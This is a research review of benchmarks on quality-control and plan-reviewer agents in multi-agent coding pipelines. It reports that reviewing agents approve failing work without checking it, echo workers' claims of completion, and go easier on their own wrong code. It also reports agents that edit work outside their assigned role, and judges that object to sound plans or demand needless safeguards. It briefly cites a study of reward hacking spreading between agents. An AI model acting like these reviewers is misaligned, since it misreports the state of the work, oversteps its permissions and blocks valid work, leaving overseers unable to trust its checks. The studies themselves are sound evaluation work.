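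paddo treats the result as a signal rather than a benchmark. The log has no control, because paddo did not have Claude review the same changes again. A second Claude review might have found many of the same bugs, since even one model's findings vary between runs. Some code also changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large change accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews.

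Song's experiment included the missing control. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, with no significant difference, so GPT-5.4 may have just been better at this task. The two models also missed the same 65 of the 150 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.3.

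The scoring method makes the results somewhat less certain. An automatic matcher credited a reviewer for pointing to the right line even if the reviewer misdescribed the error. The matcher also compared the reviews with Korean reference text, and it may have undercounted Claude's findings because 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English.

The clearest evidence that skill matters comes from Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. Claude and Codex each wrote solutions to the same 116 programming problems, and each then reviewed both sets. A reviewer could not run the code, and returned either the original program or a rewritten one. The table shows the share of final programs that passed the hidden tests:

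| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by Codex GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude was the better reviewer of both models' programs, so a reviewer from another provider did best only when Codex had written the program. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three that had failed and broke 13 that had been correct. The damage was partly due to letting the reviewer rewrite programs, since a reviewer that only reports problems can't overwrite a correct one. Even the best cross-provider pairing scored slightly below Claude working alone and cost about twice as much per problem.

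The pilot in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* seems to show that a second agent can instead catch what the first missed. In each of its 20 tasks, one provider's agent answered a question about a real codebase and the other provider's agent reviewed the answer. Eight reviews contained a finding that would have substantially improved the answer. Six were among Codex's ten reviews of Claude's answers, and two were among Claude's ten reviews of Codex's.

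These counts aren't enough to rank the two reviewers, because the tasks differed between the directions and a single Claude model judged every finding once. With only 20 tasks, the true share of useful reviews could plausibly be from 19% to 64%. The pilot also had no same-provider reviews for comparison, and one of its two authors develops the software it tested.

In Sion and April's preregistered comparison, GPT-5.5 detected fewer faults than a QC agent running on the worker's own model, which also counts against always using a different model for review. So far, the studies support choosing a reviewer that is good at the specific task, and adding one from another provider when it finds errors that a second review by the first reviewer would miss. The next section gives the results for TeamBench's mixed-provider teams.

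### Tests that don't depend on the reviewer's knowledge

Checking the work against something that doesn't depend on either model's memory can also reduce errors that both models miss. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends two types of test for this.

A property test checks a rule that must always hold, such as that an account balance can never become negative, by generating thousands of inputs to try to break it. The inputs don't depend on which cases the coding agent thought of. But an agent may still choose the property, and a property based on a misread brief would repeat the mistake.

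A differential test runs an old system and its replacement on the same inputs and flags any difference for investigation. This works well when the new system is supposed to behave like the old one. The test doesn't show whether the old behaviour was right, so any intended changes have to go on a list of approved exceptions.

The same approach could expose some plan flaws. In the customer example, the count at the end of the quarter contradicts the answer of 120, so a QC agent could detect the error even if it doesn't know that contracts can lapse.

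## How often QC agents approve failing work, and what a rejection achieves

Two 2026 benchmarks measured how often QC agents approve failing work. TeamBench (Kim et al., May) compared QC agents' verdicts with a grader's results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, November) tested newer models that could run the code they reviewed, and also measured what workers did after a rejection.

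### TeamBench's five conditions

To find out what each role contributes, Kim and colleagues ran the same tasks under five conditions:

| Condition | Reads the full requirements | Edits the work | Certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | single agent | single agent | single agent |
| Restricted | nobody | single agent | nobody |
| Full team | planner and QC agent | worker | QC agent |
| Team without a planner | QC agent | worker | QC agent |
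| Team without a QC agent | planner | worker | nobody |

Of the 851 task templates, 650 come from real bug reports in open-source projects. Another 161 have critical constraints that appear only in the full requirements, so the worker depends on the planner to pass them on. The grader gives an overall pass or fail, plus partial credit for each check the work satisfies.

### Half of the failing work approved

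To measure the verdicts, Kim and colleagues put three small commercial models into the three roles in all 27 possible combinations. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times, for a total of 2,025 runs. In 1,083 of them, there was both a verdict and a grader result to compare it with. The last two columns of this table follow from the published counts:

| QC agent | Verdicts | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Wrong share of all work judged | Wrong share of approved work |
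|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 | 60% | 0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 199 | 77% | 19% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 553 | 36% | 3% | 78% | 57% |
| All three | 1,083 | 49.4% | 6.6% | 72% | 57% |

The QC agents approved 384 of the 778 wrong submissions and rejected only 20 of the 305 right ones. Because workers failed so often, approved work was more likely to be wrong than right, whichever model approved it. Gemini-3 Flash's approval was almost uninformative, since the work it approved was wrong nearly as often as all the work it reviewed.

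The other 942 runs had no valid verdict because of harness errors, timeouts or unfinished turns. If each counts as the rejection of a wrong submission, the false-accept rate falls to 22.3%. That figure suits a pipeline that releases nothing without explicit approval, but it includes rejections the QC agents never made. If missing verdicts count as failures instead, the QC agent failed in 66.5% of runs.

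The missing verdicts were also spread unevenly across the models. Each model served as QC agent in 675 runs, but only 199 of Gemini-3 Flash's runs had a verdict, compared with 553 of GPT-5.4 Mini's. The overall false-accept rate of 49.4% therefore gives more weight to the best of the three models. A simple average of the three models' rates would be 58%.

Some of these approvals might have been correct if the grader was too strict. To check, Kim and colleagues repeated the calculation on 57 tasks that had passed an audit. The audit required, among other things, evidence that some solution could satisfy the grader. The false-accept rate on these tasks was 38.7%, which is lower but still far too high for a release check.

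Another part of the audit showed that a test result can easily sway a model's judgement. The same three models judged 285 runs, once with the grader's verdict in view and once without it. Their agreement (Fleiss's kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges) was 0.74 with the verdict and 0.07 without it. The grader had passed 14% of the runs, while Gemini-3 Flash passed 15% with the verdict and 53% without it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that showing QC agents an automatic pass signal raised the false-accept rate for most of them.

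### Three patterns of wrong approval

Kim and colleagues found three recurring patterns in the 384 false accepts. In an "optimistic verdict", the QC agent approves the work without looking at the worker's evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this most often. In an "echo verdict", the QC agent repeats the worker's claim to have finished without checking it against the requirements. This was most common with Gemini-3 Flash. In the third pattern, the QC agent tries to rewrite the work instead of judging it.

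Each pattern has a different possible fix. Requiring the QC agent to cite evidence for every requirement would make an optimistic verdict easy to spot. Hiding the worker's closing message from the QC agent would give it less to repeat, though the logs may contain similar claims. File permissions can stop a QC agent from rewriting the work.

Kim and colleagues compared agent roles set only by prompts with roles enforced by permissions, on 25 tasks with models from three providers. In the prompt-only version, the agents shared their tools and message history. QC agents tried to edit the worker's code 256 times in that version and 72 times when permissions enforced the roles. The teams passed 42.7% of runs with prompts alone and 40.5% with enforced roles, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

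Once a QC agent has rewritten the work, no independent agent has checked the final version. That is a reason to enforce the roles, even though the pass rate alone gives none. However, enforcement didn't make the agents keep to their roles in general. Workers did more of the planning themselves (416 planning events compared with 261), and the share of turns in which an agent stepped outside its role barely changed (6.2% compared with 6.4%).

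### Was the team better off without its QC agent?

In a separate comparison on 155 tasks, removing the QC agent from the full team raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. Adding a planner to a team without one raised it by 2.4 points. The full team scored 0.5 points higher than a single agent with full access, which is not a significant difference.

All the agents in that comparison ran on Gemini-3 Flash, the model with the highest false-accept rate of the three, so the result is weak evidence about better QC agents. Results on TeamBench's leaderboard, which covers 90 tasks and 13 models, are more mixed. With a QC agent, the pass rate fell from 34.4% to 27.8% for GPT-5.4 teams, but rose from 33.3% to 37.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 teams and from 1.1% to 28.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 teams. The Haiku increase is hard to trust, because the same model working alone did much worse with the full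 requirements (12.2%) than without them (31.1%), so something other than checking probably affected its scores.

Kim and colleagues also sorted the 155 tasks by the single agent's score. The full team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent on the lowest-scoring fifth of tasks and 8.8 points higher on the next fifth, but 7 to 10 points lower on the other three fifths. Some of this pattern would appear even if teams and single agents were equally good. Some tasks fall in the lowest group because the single agent had an unlucky run, and a second attempt at them, by a team or a single agent, would tend to score higher. Likewise, lucky runs put some tasks in the highest group, where a second attempt would tend to score lower.

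Two tasks show how a rejection can help or hurt. In the first, a project in several programming languages failed to build because its tools expected different file layouts. Only the full requirements specified the correct layout. The single agent spent most of its effort on the wrong part of the build and scored 0.45 out of 1. In the team, the planner relayed the correct layout, the QC agent rejected two attempts that broke the build, and the final version scored 1.

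The other task was a bug in how Django combines database queries. A team without a QC agent scored 0.33. In the full team, the QC agent read a patch that would have improved the score and asked for an unnecessary safeguard. The worker overdid the change and broke an existing test, which lowered the score to 0.25. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses on easier tasks partly to edits by the QC agent. But an agent with enforced permissions can't write to the worker's files, so the harm more likely came from rework the QC agent requested, as it did here.

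### Mixing providers

TeamBench's mixed teams fit the previous section's conclusion that there is little support for choosing a reviewer simply because it comes from another provider. The best combination, a Google planner with an Anthropic worker and QC agent, passed 26.7% of its 75 runs, compared with 22.7% for the all-Anthropic team, and cost about half as much ($20.52 compared with $39.58). The difference in passes is only three runs, and the rankings changed a lot when Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment.

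The winning team's worker and QC agent also ran on the same model, so its result doesn't support using different models for those two roles. The evidence for the lower cost is stronger. On average, teams did best with GPT-5.4 Mini as the QC agent, and it also had the lowest false-accept rate.

### People in the same roles

Kim and colleagues also ran 40 sessions with 18 people:

| Session | Sessions | Median time | Final verdict "pass" | Passed every check when regraded |
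|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 12 | 11 minutes | not recorded | 1 |
| One person with two agents | 17 | 3 minutes | 16 | 4 |
| Three people in separate roles | 11 | 26 minutes | 11 | 0 |

The last column may be too low, because the regrading couldn't fully reproduce one of the tests. Much of the work was close to finished, with the median team submission satisfying 83% of the checks, but a person certified every team submission as complete. People working with agents usually approved the output within minutes, after a median of two recorded actions.

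Participants in the three-person teams named missed verification as a main problem in only 4 of their 32 surveys, compared with 17 for time pressure and 14 for information that another role held. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the agents' high false-accept rate. But people usually don't know when they have overlooked an error, so the surveys can't show that participants checked well. Their verdicts suggest that they didn't, at least on these mostly difficult tasks.

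TeamBench's QC agents couldn't run code, and the models behind the 49.4% figure were compact ones that now have newer successors. BOBA-Bench's reviewers had neither handicap.

### BOBA-Bench: 20 requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta built 280 chains of 20 programming requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The worker starts each request in a fresh conversation, with the code from the previous one. Hidden tests run after every request, but the worker never sees the results. If the worker submits a request as complete and its tests fail, the error is a "silent miss", and the next request builds on the faulty code.

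On average, the ten models completed 51% of chains, meaning the final code passed every hidden test. Rates ranged from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. In just under 40% of attempts, the worker got through the whole chain without missing a request or breaking anything that had worked before.

The paper gives two very different figures for single requests. Its summary says that the models complete 95% of requests "taken one at a time". This is close to the 94.5% that the ten models averaged when the code beneath each request was the developers' own, and so correct. The other figure, 66% to 84% depending on the model, comes from the chains, where a request counts as complete only if the worker has also fixed any earlier failures. If a worker misses a detail in request 5 of 20 and never fixes it, requests 5 to 20 all count as incomplete, so its completion rate is 4 in 20 even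 if it does everything else perfectly.

The fall from 95% to 51% could occur even if errors didn't make later work worse. A worker that succeeds on 95% of independent requests would complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), which is close to the share of attempts that had no failures. The 51% is higher because workers fixed some failures before the end of the chain.

Better evidence comes from having models attempt the same request twice, once on the developers' code and once on code with a silent miss in it:

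| Worker | Failed on the developers' code | Failed on code with a silent miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two are too large for that. When agents' code had passed the hidden tests, later requests that built on it succeeded almost as often as those that built on the developers' code, with a gap of at most 4 points for any model. A QC agent that catches an error early therefore also makes later requests easier.

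A QC agent that tests only the latest request would still miss many errors. In 38.5% of the chains' first failures, the code passed all the tests for the new request and broke only older behaviour. One example comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was to add three decorators, which are labels that programmers attach to a function, and GPT-5.6 implemented them correctly. Request 9 was to make the decorators work in combination. In a new conversation, GPT-5.6 saw that the previous commit had only just added them and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". Its redesign passed the test for request 9 but failed two tests from request 8. The QC agent would have needed the earlier request or its tests to catch this.

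### Reviewers that could run the code

Cuadron and Gupta then asked whether the same ten models could find such errors as reviewers. For each model, they took 109 wrong implementations from the chains and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every reviewer judged all 2,180 items without being told which model had written them. Each could write and run tests and make up to 60 model calls per item.

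On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time. Half of the items were correct, so accepting everything would have scored 50%. The reviewers fell into two groups, with seven lenient models and three strict ones:

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Both items in a pair judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
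| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

The strict reviewers' lower false-accept rates are misleading because these reviewers rejected correct work almost as often as wrong work. Judging by its figures, GPT-6 Astra gave both items in a pair the same verdict about five times in six. Its verdict seems to have depended more on the request than on whether the code was right.

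The reviewers' own tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, but the verdicts in those reviews were hardly more accurate. Depending on the reviewer, the tests failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs. TeamBench's ban on running code may therefore have mattered less than it appears.

The GPT models were more lenient when reviewing their own work. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. But each also rejected only 14% to 34% of its own correct implementations, compared with 45% to 61% of other models'. These differences almost cancel out, so the GPT models were about equally poor at judging their own work and other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 was also more lenient towards its own work, accepting 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models'.

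This was a hard test because the workers had already submitted every wrong implementation as finished, usually after running their own tests, so obvious errors were rare. Reviewers would probably do better on a random sample of work, but a QC agent mostly receives errors that the worker has missed. Some of the "wrong" work may also have been acceptable. When Cuadron and Gupta had models examine all 4,787 failed requests from the chains, the models attributed about 17% to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or contradicted it. No reviewer could infer such a test from the specification.

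### What one rejection achieved

Records of failed runs can't show how often a rejection leads to a successful repair. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by telling workers when their code had failed external verification. They asked the workers to fix the code to satisfy the previous specification, but didn't tell them what was wrong. The signal came from the hidden tests, so it represents a QC agent that catches every error those tests can detect.

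In the main version, if any request except the last left a test failing, the worker received this message and had one repair round in a fresh conversation. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. All ten models improved, by 1 to 22 points, though three of the gains could be due to chance. With the message, workers fixed 28% to 60% of newly failing tests by the end of the next request, compared with 8% to 30% without it.

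The repairs also broke working tests. The share of chains in which this happened at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, although the increase was statistically clear for only four models. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the fresh conversation, since the worker has to figure out how the code works before it can fix it. The repair rounds added 47 to 294 model calls per chain.

In another version, five models received the message in the same conversation in which they had made the mistake. Here a chain counted as complete only if every request passed, after a repair round if necessary:

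| Worker | Errors fixed in one round | Next request failed after a repair | Next request failed without a repair | Chains completed without messages | Chains completed with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.6% | 5.7% | 22.7% | 65.7% | 77.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.4% | 5.1% | 28.2% | 52.1% | 68.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 8.5% | 31.1% | 27.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.0% | 12.4% | 30.0% | 43.9% | 59.3% |
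| Kimi K3 | 29.4% | 3.4% | 25.0% | 48.2% | at least 56.1% |

After a successful repair, the next request failed about as rarely as it did on code that had been right from the start. The comparison between repaired and unrepaired code isn't controlled, because workers were more likely to fix the easier errors. When three of the models continued from the broken code in a new conversation without the message, the next request failed about as often as before, or slightly more often.

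### Naming the failing test

More than half of the errors survived a bare rejection. Cuadron and Gupta tried two ways of improving on it with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, again in the original conversation. One was to add the names of the failing tests, and the other was to repeat the bare message after each failed repair:

| Feedback | Errors fixed by GPT-5.6 | Errors fixed by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare message, one round | 30.0% | 29.5% |
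| Failing tests named, one round | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| Bare message, up to three rounds | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| Bare message, up to eight rounds | 53.9% | 58.7% |

Naming the failed tests once achieved about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. Repetition also typically used more than 70 model calls on each error that the worker never fixed. In fresh conversations, workers fixed only a tenth to a third of their errors after a bare message, and a quarter to a half when told which tests had failed.

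A QC agent in ordinary use has no hidden tests to name, but it can describe the input it tried, the result it saw and the result it expected. These details give the worker something to check, which a bare verdict does not. This may help explain why the QC agent that Zhang and colleagues tested, which reported its findings to the worker, raised the number of solved tasks even though BOBA-Bench's reviewers were poor at giving verdicts.

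### What wrong rejections cost

Cuadron and Gupta also sent the message to workers whose code was correct. They ran 100 chains with each of two models and varied the share of correct submissions that received a false alarm. Real failures still always triggered the message:

| Correct submissions rejected | Chains completed, GPT-5.6 | Chains completed, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 64% |
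| 1 in 10 | 58% | 64% |
| 3 in 10 | 46% | 61% |
| 5 in 10 | 47% | 53% |
| No messages of any kind | 44% | 49% |

When their correct code was rejected, BOBA-Bench's workers changed it in about 99% of cases, but the new version still passed the hidden tests in all but 1% to 2%. By contrast, the worker that rejected invalid complaints in Sion and April's study had received a description of each failure. A single false alarm did little damage in BOBA-Bench, but the damage added up over 20 requests. When half of the correct submissions were rejected, most of the benefit disappeared, and the unnecessary repair rounds used about a third of all model calls.

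The gains from rejection depend on a check that catches every error, and none of the ten reviewers came close. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected at most 23% of the wrong implementations. If workers fixed 45% of the errors it rejected, about the best one-round rate, they would remove only around 10% of all errors. GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60%, which would raise the share removed to 27%, but it also rejected 58% of correct work, a higher rate than any in the false-alarm experiment. These estimates assume that the errors a reviewer catches are as hard to fix as the rest, and that the reviewer reports only "failed".

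## Checking the plan before and during the work

TeamBench and BOBA-Bench asked QC agents to judge finished work, when a plan flaw is expensive to fix. Several designs aim a check at the plan itself, or at the steps where a bad plan does the most damage:

| Design | When it runs | What the check uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan reviewer | before the worker starts | the request, the available tools and the plan | approval, or a list of defects for the planner |
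| Planner-written checks | after each subtask | the subtask's output and tests from the planner | pass or fail, with the reason |
| Fixed rules, then a model judge | before the work and after each answer | the plan, then each answer and its evidence | acceptance, another attempt or a refusal to answer |
| Selected step checks | during the work | the output of a few chosen steps | a confirmed or corrected output |

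The customer-loss example is a useful test for all of them. The planner took "lost" to mean "cancelled", so the firm counted 120 cancellations and missed 80 lapsed contracts.

### Reviewing the plan before the worker starts

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tested a reviewer that reads the user's request, the list of tools and the plan before the worker starts. It is prompted to check that every part of the request corresponds to at least one step, that each step names a real tool and the values it needs, and that later steps use only results that earlier steps produce. The reviewer lists any missing parts, blocked steps and broken links, and ends with "approved" or "needs revision". The planner can revise the plan up to twice.

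The reviewer approves the plan by default. It may ask for a revision only if it finds a specific defect that a different plan would fix, and its prompt rules out objections about style or a lack of exhaustive checking. Jiang and colleagues chose this rule because earlier research had found that language models flag too many false problems when asked to correct themselves.

They tried the reviewer on MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require many different tools, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the worker throughout:

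| Planner | Plan reviewer | Accuracy | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | none | 69.9% | not given |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 74.5% | $0.043 |
| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | $0.039 |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 80.4% | $0.042 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | $0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | 75.3% | $0.050 |

The reviewer helped most when it was a better planner than the model it reviewed. Review by GPT-5.4 raised GLM-5.1's score by 13.9 points, while review by GLM-5.1 lowered GPT-5.4's by 5.1. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a reviewer is worth using only if it could have planned better than the planner. But a developer who has a better planner could let it write the plan instead. GPT-5.4 scored 80.4% as the planner, and the further 3.4 points from using it as a reviewer could be due to chance, since the margins of error are typically 2 to 3 points.

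On questions about financial documents, adding Qwen3.5-27B as the reviewer raised accuracy from 53.3% to 62.7%. Jiang and colleagues present this as the same pattern, but they give no result for Qwen3.5-27B planning for that worker, so it isn't clear that the reviewer was the better planner. All these scores are for whole teams, so they don't show how often the reviewer rejected a sound plan.

This reviewer would probably approve the cancellation plan, because the plan has a step for the manager's one question and that step can run. It would probably catch the omission if the request had included the words "include lapsed contracts", because no step would cover that instruction.

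Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, measured the reviewer's mistakes. As plans, they used 100 recordings of people operating a simulated household robot. The recordings contained 1,408 actions, and annotators had marked the errors. A judge model received the goal and the list of actions, commented on each action, and identified any to remove and any that were missing. A second model revised the list, and the two repeated this until the judge had no more objections, for at most five rounds.

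In a single pass, GPT o4-mini found 80% of the errors, and 93% of its objections were right. DeepSeek-R1 found only 68% but made no wrong objections. A set of hand-written rules found 22%. Over repeated rounds, Gemini 2.5's detection rate rose from 74% to 89%, with 99% of its objections right. GPT o4-mini reached 90% when DeepSeek-R1 did the revising, but a fifth of its objections were then wrong. In a task of setting a dinner table, a judge wrongly marked picking up a second plate for removal.

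After three rounds, 96.5% of the lists had stopped changing, which shows that the judge had no more objections but not that the plans were right. The detection rates combine unneeded actions with missing ones, so they don't show how well the judges found omissions. In the customer example, the judge could notice the missing step only if it already allowed for the possibility that customers can leave without cancelling.

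### When a review makes the plan worse

A plan reviewer that objects too often does more than waste time, because the planner may respond by spoiling a good plan. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GNNVerifier*, compared several ways of checking a plan and then revising it once. GPT-4o wrote and revised the plans, which covered four collections of tool-use tasks:

| Check before the revision | AI pipelines | Multimedia | Everyday services | UltraTool |
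|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check or revision | 34.2% | 49.6% | 72.8% | 36.8% |
| Model revises its own plan | 31.2% | 48.4% | 48.2% | 30.8% |
| Model compares the subtasks with the request | 34.0% | 50.7% | 46.8% | 26.5% |
| Fixed rule on which tools can connect | 34.8% | 51.6% | 72.8% | 42.4% |
| Trained checker | 43.8% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 42.8% |

The figures are the share of plans that exactly matched a reference plan, so other workable plans count as wrong. This strict scoring doesn't easily explain the drop on everyday services, though. When the model revised its own plans there, its score for choosing the right tools barely changed (97.1% before, 96.9% after), but its score for connecting them in the right order fell from 84.2% to 60.1%.

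The trained checker is a small neural network. Hao and colleagues trained it on correct plans and on damaged copies in which they swapped a tool, removed steps or merged several steps into one. Of the damaged copies, they kept only those whose remaining steps still fitted together, so the network had to learn that a plan can run and still be incomplete. The checker scores the whole plan and marks the risky places. The language model may edit only those places, and the pipeline keeps the new version only if its score is higher.

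That last rule is a simple protection against over-correction, and a developer could use it with other kinds of reviewer. The network is harder to reuse, because it needs thousands of example plans from the same field. It would flag the cancellation plan only if the training plans for similar questions had included a step for lapsed contracts.

### Checks that the planner writes for each subtask

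Xu and colleagues' pipeline, VeriMAP, has the planner write the tests along with the instructions. It works like this:

1. The planner splits the task into subtasks, records which ones depend on which, and gives every input and output a name. For each subtask it also writes several checks, which are either short Python tests or questions for a language model.
2. The worker carries out a subtask, using the named results of earlier ones.
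3. The verifier runs all the checks, and the subtask passes only if every check passes.
4. If a check fails, the worker tries again with the error message, for up to three attempts.
5. If the last attempt also fails, the planner receives the record and writes a new plan, and the work restarts from the beginning. The pipeline gives up after five rounds.

In one of the olympiad problems, the worker had to determine whether there is a value of *x* that never solves (1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0, whatever the value of *a*. The worker rearranged the equation to give *a* as a fraction, saw that the denominator is zero when *x* is 2 or −2, and gave both numbers as the answer. But −2 solves the equation for every *a*, so only 2 is right. A general-purpose verifier that saw only the current step's context accepted both. The planner's test substituted each number into the original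 equation and rejected −2, and the worker then corrected its answer.

Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a pipeline that had a general-purpose verifier and with a single agent. Both pipelines used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the worker:

| Tasks | GPT-4.1 alone | General-purpose verifier | Planner-written checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
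| Short programs (HumanEval) | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| Harder programs (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| School mathematics | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

The planner's checks did better than the general-purpose verifier on every set, and by 12 points on the harder programs and the olympiad problems. The advantage over GPT-4.1 working alone is much smaller, at three tasks out of 74 on the harder programs. Much of VeriMAP's score also comes from replanning. Without it, VeriMAP solved 32.0% of the olympiad problems.

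Results depended heavily on the planner. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, VeriMAP answered 64.6% of the news questions, compared with 79.0% for the general-purpose verifier and 84.4% for Claude alone. When GPT-4.1 wrote the checks for those questions, nearly all of them were in ordinary language rather than code.

#### Can the planner's checks catch the planner's mistake?

Xu and colleagues also counted how often the checks were wrong. Their figures appear to be shares of all tasks, so dividing them by the share of wrong answers gives an estimate of the false-accept rate. On that reading, the planner's checks accepted about 94% of the wrong answers to olympiad problems and all of the wrong answers in school mathematics. On the harder programs they accepted only about 39%, but rejected about half of the right answers. These estimates are rough, since one of the figures for the general-purpose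 verifier is larger than the share of its answers that were wrong.

The counts don't separate misread tasks from other mistakes. In the customer example, the planner might check that the answer is a whole number, is no larger than 2,000, and equals the number of cancellation dates in the quarter. The answer of 120 passes all three checks.

The checks could still catch the omission if one of them used data that the misreading hadn't affected, such as the customer count at the end of the quarter. The answer of 120 would fail that test every time, and the planner would have to write a new plan. VeriMAP's prompt includes instructions to test format, function and unusual cases, but not to do this kind of cross-check. Alternatively, a separate agent could write the tests from the user's request before seeing the plan, as in Sion and April's specification-first condition, though Xu and colleagues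 did not try this.

### Fixed rules before a model's judgement

In Afoud and Wu's design, VReAct, ordinary code checks plans and answers against rules before a model reviews them. The code takes almost no compute, so running it first avoids model calls on plans and answers that break the rules.

Eleven rules, called gates, apply to the plan. Nine check its structure, for example whether it repeats a subtask, refers to a step that doesn't exist or names an unavailable tool. The other two apply only to arithmetic. A plan judge then checks whether the steps would answer the question if each one succeeded. If no plan passes both the gates and the judge within a fixed number of attempts, the pipeline instead gives the worker the whole question as a single task. Seven more gates check each answer, and an answer judge checks whether the evidence supports it. The pipeline returns either an accepted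 answer or a refusal with the reason.

Fixed rules can also test whether a plan covers everything on a list. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes a validator that rejects any plan whose final actions don't match the pending operations one to one. This rule would catch the missing count if the list had separate entries for cancellations and lapsed contracts, but the plan would pass if the list came from the planner's misreading.

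Afoud and Wu's pilot was tiny. It used five questions, each needing four lookups, and an older Llama model with 8 billion parameters, for 47 runs in total:

| Version | Runs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 10 | 0 |
| Worker and planner | 10 | 0 |
| Worker and gates | 10 | 8 |
| Worker, planner and gates | 10 | 1 |
| Worker, planner, gates and judges | 7 | 4 |

The plan judge ran in five of the last seven runs and rejected the plan every time. It repeatedly objected that "the plan does not guarantee that X is the same as Y". No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so the planner could not satisfy the judge by rewriting the plan.

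Rejecting every plan helped, because the pipeline fell back to working without one and answered four of the five questions, the same rate as the version with gates and no planner. When Afoud and Wu switched the plan judge off for two runs, the pipeline followed its plans and found no answer in either. The judge was therefore right to reject plans that mostly didn't work, but since it rejected every plan, it hasn't shown that it can recognise a good one.

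The cancellation plan would pass the gates. The judge's stock objection would then happen to be right, because the plan does not guarantee that cancelled customers are the same as lost customers. The pipeline would drop the plan and give the worker the manager's own question, which does contain the word "lose". But a developer who had seen the judge raise the same objection to every plan would have little reason to take it seriously.

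The pilot can't show how much the gates contributed. The versions with gates also had safeguards that stopped the worker from repeating an action, and those alone might explain why the worker no longer ran until it hit a limit. Each version's ten runs were two passes over the same five questions, with the model set to give the same output each time. The judges ran on the same small model as the worker.

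Gates miss some errors too. The plan in the Sebastian Cabot example passed all of them despite its mismatched steps. Afoud and Wu have designed a rule that would catch the mismatch but haven't built it. They also suggest a sensible way to find new rules. A team could run a judge during development, turn each of its recurring catches into a rule, and keep the judge in ordinary use only for errors that no rule can catch. For example, their answer judge once caught the worker submitting a placeholder instead of an answer, and they found that three lines of code could catch the same error.

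### Choosing which steps to check

Checking every step can cost far more than the work itself. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that a single check could increase the cost of a step by a factor of up to 53, so they looked for the steps where a check would matter most.

In one study, researchers damaged one step of a workflow at a time, by altering its instruction, removing some of the information passed to it or replacing its output, and measured how much worse the final result became. Across more than 100 workflows and 15,000 runs, errors in the last step did the most harm, since no later step could correct them. Errors in the first step did the second most harm, because a misread instruction can affect everything after it. Among the steps in between, those that combined more inputs were more vulnerable.

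If *k* checks are allowed, Sherlock follows that order, checking the last step, then the first, and then the middle steps with the most inputs until it has used all *k*. With three checks, it would cover the first step, the last step, and the middle step with the most inputs.

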